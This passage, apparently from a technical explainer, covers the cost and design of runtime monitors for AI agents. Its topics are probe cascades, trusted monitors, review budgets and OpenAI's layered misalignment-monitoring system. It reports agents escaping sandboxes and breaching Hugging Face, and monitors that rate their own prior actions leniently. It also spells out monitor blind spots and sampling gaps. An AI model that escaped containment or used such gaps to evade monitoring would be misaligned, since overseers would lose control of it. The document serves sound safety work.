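The 40-fold compute saving for chatbots does not apply to long agent sessions. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the second monitor rates about two of the 40 actions, but without a cached history each rating uses 0.13 units of compute on average, compared with 0.025 for a monitor that rates every action.

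| Design | Cost of the session |
|---|---|
| Probe alone | close to 0 |
| Probe, then a 300-token rating on 5.5% of actions | 0.28 |
| Probe, then a 300-token rating on 10% | 0.51 |
| One-token verdict, then a 300-token rating on 8.5% | 0.75 |
| 300-token rating on every action | 1.00 |
| Probe, then a model at five times the price on 5.5% | 1.41 |
| Model at five times the price on every action | 5.00 |

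The probe still uses 72% less compute than rating every action. It also cuts the time each session waits for a blocking monitor to write its output from two minutes to about seven seconds. But the limit of about 20% for a first check that uses no compute applies here too, so a noisy probe that escalates more actions than that uses more compute than having no first check.

The probe saves the most money when the second check is expensive. If the probe sends 5.5% of actions to the second check, a developer can use a model at five times the price for that check, and monitoring costs an average of 1.41 ordinary ratings per action. This is less than the price of rating every action twice with the ordinary model.

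### Combining the probe's score with the model's

The developer can also keep the probe's score and average it with the second model's rating, as Anthropic does. The final score in Anthropic's system is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose a positive score suggests that an action is harmful. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is 1.3, so a strongly positive probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score. In Claude Code's cascade, the second check could have cleared the action by itself.

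Averaging a probe's score with a classifier's helps because the two make different errors. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it took less compute. They chose the weights on the same attacks they used for testing, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

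The price makes this combination attractive. Adding a second model of equal price takes the reference session from 1.00 to 2.00, while adding a probe leaves it at about 1.00. Even a fairly inaccurate probe can be worth including. With the best weights, and with both scores on the same scale, a second rater improves the average whenever

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two raters' errors, $\sigma_1$ is the better rater's typical error and $\sigma_2$ is the worse one's. A probe whose errors are 1.5 times as large as the model's helps at any correlation below 0.67. At a correlation of 0.2, giving it about a quarter of the weight reduces the typical error by 10%. Few developers would pay for a second model to get that, but from a probe it costs almost nothing.

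The evidence for combining probes with text classifiers is weaker for agents. When Gao screened prompts for high-stakes situations with false alarms limited to 5%, a text classifier caught 38%, a probe caught 50% and the two together caught 64%. Of the 38 agent cases, the text classifier and the probe each caught two, and together they caught one.

Belenky and colleagues also found signs that their classifier and GPT-5.4 relied on the same evidence. Removing the two actions that mattered most to the classifier lowered GPT-5.4's AUC from 0.951 to 0.930, while removing two random actions barely changed it. The effect is small, but it suggests that a small classifier may add little to a language model's rating when it is trained on the same text the model reads. A probe on the agent's activations is more likely to make different mistakes from the model's.

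## A small trusted monitor on every action and costly review for a few

A developer who can't run a probe can have a small language model rate every action, then use the rest of the budget to have a strong model or a person review the few actions rated most dangerous. The design comes from AI control evaluations, which test how safely people can use an untrusted agent.

The small model is called a trusted monitor because it is judged to be honest, not because it is skilled. Small models tend to qualify because they are less able to plan a deception, but this also makes them weaker raters.

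At the December 2026 prices given earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5 would rate a million actions for about $500. If a person takes five minutes per review and earns $60 an hour, each review costs $5, so the same $500 buys 100 reviews. Most of the budget goes to review, and how many dangerous actions the reviewers find depends mainly on how well the monitor ranks the actions.

A developer can also pick the actions for review with a fixed rule instead of a first monitor. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI does this in Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands, and a separate agent reviews only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to review and the reviewer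 denied 7. Codex found a safer way to proceed after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720 requests. The rule takes no compute, but the reviewer never checks what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't stop a damaging edit to a file that the agent is allowed to change.

### Dividing the budget between a second monitor and review

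A developer with two monitors of different quality can spend part of the budget on running the better one and the rest on review. *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025) treats the split as an optimisation problem. A post on the same method, *Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors*, gives an example that sets the price of one language-model rating at $1, which puts a probe score at $0.000001 and a review at $20. "Review" can mean any costly response, including a refusal that loses a customer.

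The developer wants the highest possible recall for an average of $1 per harmless output:

$$20\,P(\text{review}\mid\text{harmless}) + P(\text{model called}\mid\text{harmless}) + 0.000001 \le 1$$

The limit covers only harmless outputs because dangerous ones are too rare to add much to the bill. The best plan for this budget runs as follows:

1. The probe scores every output.
2. If the score is between −0.01 and 2.18, the language model rates the output too. This happens on 19.6% of harmless outputs and costs $0.196 on average.
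3. The remaining $0.804 pays for review of 4% of harmless outputs.
4. The software ranks all outputs by how strongly their scores point to danger, and the reviewers work down from the top until the money runs out.

This plan sends 93.7% of the dangerous outputs to review. The language model rates only outputs in the middle band of probe scores, because its rating is unlikely to change the decision for the others. Above 2.18 the probe's score is enough to justify a review, and below −0.01 even a worrying rating from the language model would rarely justify one.

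The ranking in step 4 uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a score $m$ occurs on dangerous and harmless outputs:

$$\ell(m) = \frac{P(m \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(m \mid \text{harmless})}$$

If a pair of scores turns up on 2% of dangerous outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones, its ratio is 20. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no ranking catches more dangerous outputs at the same false positive rate than ranking by this ratio. If reviewers skipped a high-ratio output for a low-ratio one, they would find fewer dangerous outputs for each harmless one they read.

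The ratio also puts outputs with one score and outputs with two on the same scale. Take some invented figures for the same prices and budget:

| Scores | Share of dangerous outputs | Share of harmless outputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe middling, model high | 35% | 0.5% | 70 |
| Probe high, model not called | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| Probe middling, model middling | 15% | 3% | 5 |
| Probe middling, model low | 5% | 15.5% | 0.3 |
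| Probe low, model not called | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

The language model rates 19% of harmless outputs, which leaves enough money to review about 4% of all harmless outputs. That covers the first two rows and 85% of the third, for a recall of 88%. Without the language model, the developer could review 5% of harmless outputs but would have to choose outputs at random within the probe's middle band, and recall would fall to 52%. If the language model rated every output, it would use up the whole dollar and leave nothing for review.

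Where the developer would otherwise review every case, a $1 rating saves money if it clears more than one harmless case in 20. The case for a second monitor is even stronger when people do the reviewing. A Claude Opus 5.5 rating in the middle of the reference session, with no cached history, costs about $0.10, so it saves money on $5 reviews if it clears more than one harmless case in 50. The second monitor must also not clear many dangerous cases.

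The method searches for the best band for calling the second monitor, because no simple formula gives it. For each possible band, the software calculates the second monitor's cost, the number of reviews the remaining money would buy and the resulting recall. The developer then picks the band with the highest recall. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of monitors, but the search is practical for two to four. The search is easier if the company has set separate budgets for compute and for reviewers.

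The weak point is that ratios estimated from few examples can be so uneven that one output escapes review while another with lower scores is reviewed. In the worked example, smoothing the estimates more heavily removed this problem and lowered recall only from 93.79% to 93.19%, and the post recommends the smoother version for real use. Both figures were measured on the data used to set the rule, so recall on new activity would probably be lower.

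Reviewing 4% of actions is also far more than most companies could afford with human reviewers. For a million actions, reviewers would spend about 3,300 hours reading 40,000 cases to find about 94 of 100 dangerous actions.

### Five cheap ratings or one strong one

A small monitor needs little enough compute to run several times on every action. These repeated runs may beat a single rating from a stronger model, depending on how much of the small model's error is noise and how many times it can run for the price of one strong-model rating.

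Suppose a developer has $20,000 to monitor a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The small model has Haiku's prices and an AUC of 0.95. The strong one has Opus's prices and an AUC of 0.99. Noise makes up 36% of the variance in the small model's scores, as in the earlier error example, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each review costs $5, and the reviewers recognise every dangerous action they see. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the money buys roughly this:

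| Who rates the actions | Reviews the rest pays for | Dangerous actions caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, once | 3,900 | 37 |
| Small model, five times | 3,600 | 53 |
| Strong model, once | 900 | 57 |
| Small model once, then strong model on the top 5% | 2,940 | 66 |
| Small model five times, then strong model on the top 5% | 2,640 | 71 |

Repeating the small model's ratings costs $1,500, the price of 300 reviews, and catches 16 additional dangerous actions. The strong model ranks the actions much better but leaves money for only 900 reviews, so it hardly does better than five ratings from the small model. Using the strong model only on the 5% of actions that the small model rates highest costs less than a third as much as using it on every action, even though it must read each history without a cache.

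These results depend heavily on how much of the variance in the small model's scores is noise. If noise made up only 10%, five ratings would catch about 41 of the 100, barely more than one rating does. Apollo Research found that smaller models gained the most from repeats, which is encouraging for this design.

Repeated ratings also help only up to a point. Even if the small model in the table could rate each action an unlimited number of times without using any compute, 3,900 reviews would catch only about 60 dangerous actions, because repetition would not remove the model's systematic errors.

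OpenAI's own tests suggest that monitors do differ in ability. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI attributes part of the difference to its monitoring prompt, which it had optimised for Sol. A developer who switches to a smaller monitor should therefore rewrite the prompt for it before concluding that the model is too weak.

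### Whether the stronger model deserves trust

The strongest monitor a company can run is often the same model as the agent or a close relative of it. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, observe that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. They want outside evaluators to check separately, among other claims, that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Evidence for one claim doesn't support the others, because a monitor could score well on every detection test and still be lenient towards an agent built from the same model.

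There is some evidence of such leniency. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a study in which models acting as monitors were up to five times as likely to approve an action when it appeared as their own previous turn in the conversation. The effect came from cues in the format, not from telling the model that it had written the action. Dangerous actions get low ratings as a result, just as they would if the monitors misreported deliberately, though the monitors weren't necessarily deceiving anyone. Giving the monitor the action in a new conversation, as a document to assess, should avoid the simplest form of the problem.

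A small model is trusted mostly because its abilities are limited, and this reason gets weaker as small models improve. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. Keeping an old model as the trusted monitor avoids the first problem, but it becomes uncertain whether that model can still judge agents that keep getting more capable. It is probably better to keep the trusted model on every action, use the strong one for escalated cases, and have people check a few of the cases that the strong one clears.

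### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI runs the largest system of this kind that a company has described publicly. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking at the highest reasoning setting. By August, OpenAI had moved to a staged system that starts with activation probes and sends suspicious activity to models that use more compute.

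The change followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI notes that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. Better ratings would therefore not have helped. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

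OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, divides the system into four layers. NDTV Profit and Diario TI describe what each one does:

| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The agent's internal activations | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
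| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history; it can also run code in isolation | Serious cases go to layer 3 or straight to a person |
| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents, for sensitive workloads | The investigator decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. Layer 2 has separate investigators for security, where someone may need to step in at once, and for alignment, where the behaviour may only deserve further study.

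Training runs for the most advanced models and all internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go directly to the layer 1 reviewer. It checks their activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. NDTV Profit attributes this arrangement to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag so much of the activity that running them first would save little.

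OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. In the reference session, one pass over the finished trajectory adds 23% if the monitor uses as much compute per token as the agent, so 20% would cover a little less than one full reading of every session. This overhead is also many times that of Anthropic's newest chatbot classifiers, but agent sessions are longer, and the investigators have to reconstruct whole incidents.

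The 20% figure has limits as a benchmark. It dates from August, so it may not fit the system OpenAI described in October, and it covers compute but not the time of the people who answer alerts. It is also a percentage of monitored compute only. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute is monitored. If half were, monitoring would add 10% to its total compute. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost on to customers.

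People's time seems scarcer than compute. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from sending urgent alerts around the clock for every workload. Only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at night. Alerts from most other traffic wait until working hours, and urgent alerts are off for internal Codex traffic. Top-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

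The evidence that the system works is promising but limited. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the actual breach of Hugging Face. The replay is a weak test of how the monitors would handle a new incident, because OpenAI had already studied the July one closely when it built the system. A live case from September is more convincing. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Neither case provides a miss rate, and OpenAI's October post gives no detection rates.

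### Randomly checking what the first monitor cleared

Reviewing from the top of a ranking finds the dangers that the first monitor can recognise but provides no evidence about the others, which are among the millions of cases that nobody reviews. This is why OpenAI sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to layer 1. Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

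As a way to catch dangers, such a sample is poor. Suppose 20 dangerous cases lie among the unflagged ones. Each has a 5% chance of selection, so the sample contains one of them on average. The chance that it contains none is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

If the reviewer recognises only 80% of the dangers it examines, the chance of finding none rises to 44%. The developer would have to check about 14% of unflagged activity to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the 20.

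The sample is much more useful for measuring what the first monitor misses. Each danger found in a 5% sample suggests about 20 in the whole unflagged pool. Finding none is only mildly reassuring, because the developer can then be 95% confident only that fewer than 59 dangerous cases went unflagged, and only if the reviewer would have recognised them. Results become more informative as they accumulate over weeks. The developer can also use the missed cases to identify which kinds of danger the first monitor needs to learn, and as training examples for a probe.

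Reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions can take nearly as much compute as reviewing the flagged ones. In the reference session, adding a random 5% of the remaining actions to the 5.5% that a probe escalates raises the compute used from 0.28 to 0.52, because the monitor has to read a different history from scratch for nearly every sampled action.

Sampling whole sessions takes much less compute. If the developer picks 5% of sessions and has the monitor rate all 40 actions in each, the cache works normally and average compute rises by 0.05. Having the monitor read each sampled session once, after it ends, adds about 0.01. But dangerous actions in the same session enter the sample together or not at all. If all 20 missed dangerous actions came from two sessions, a 5% sample of sessions would contain none of them 90% of the time, compared with 36% when the developer samples actions one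 by one.
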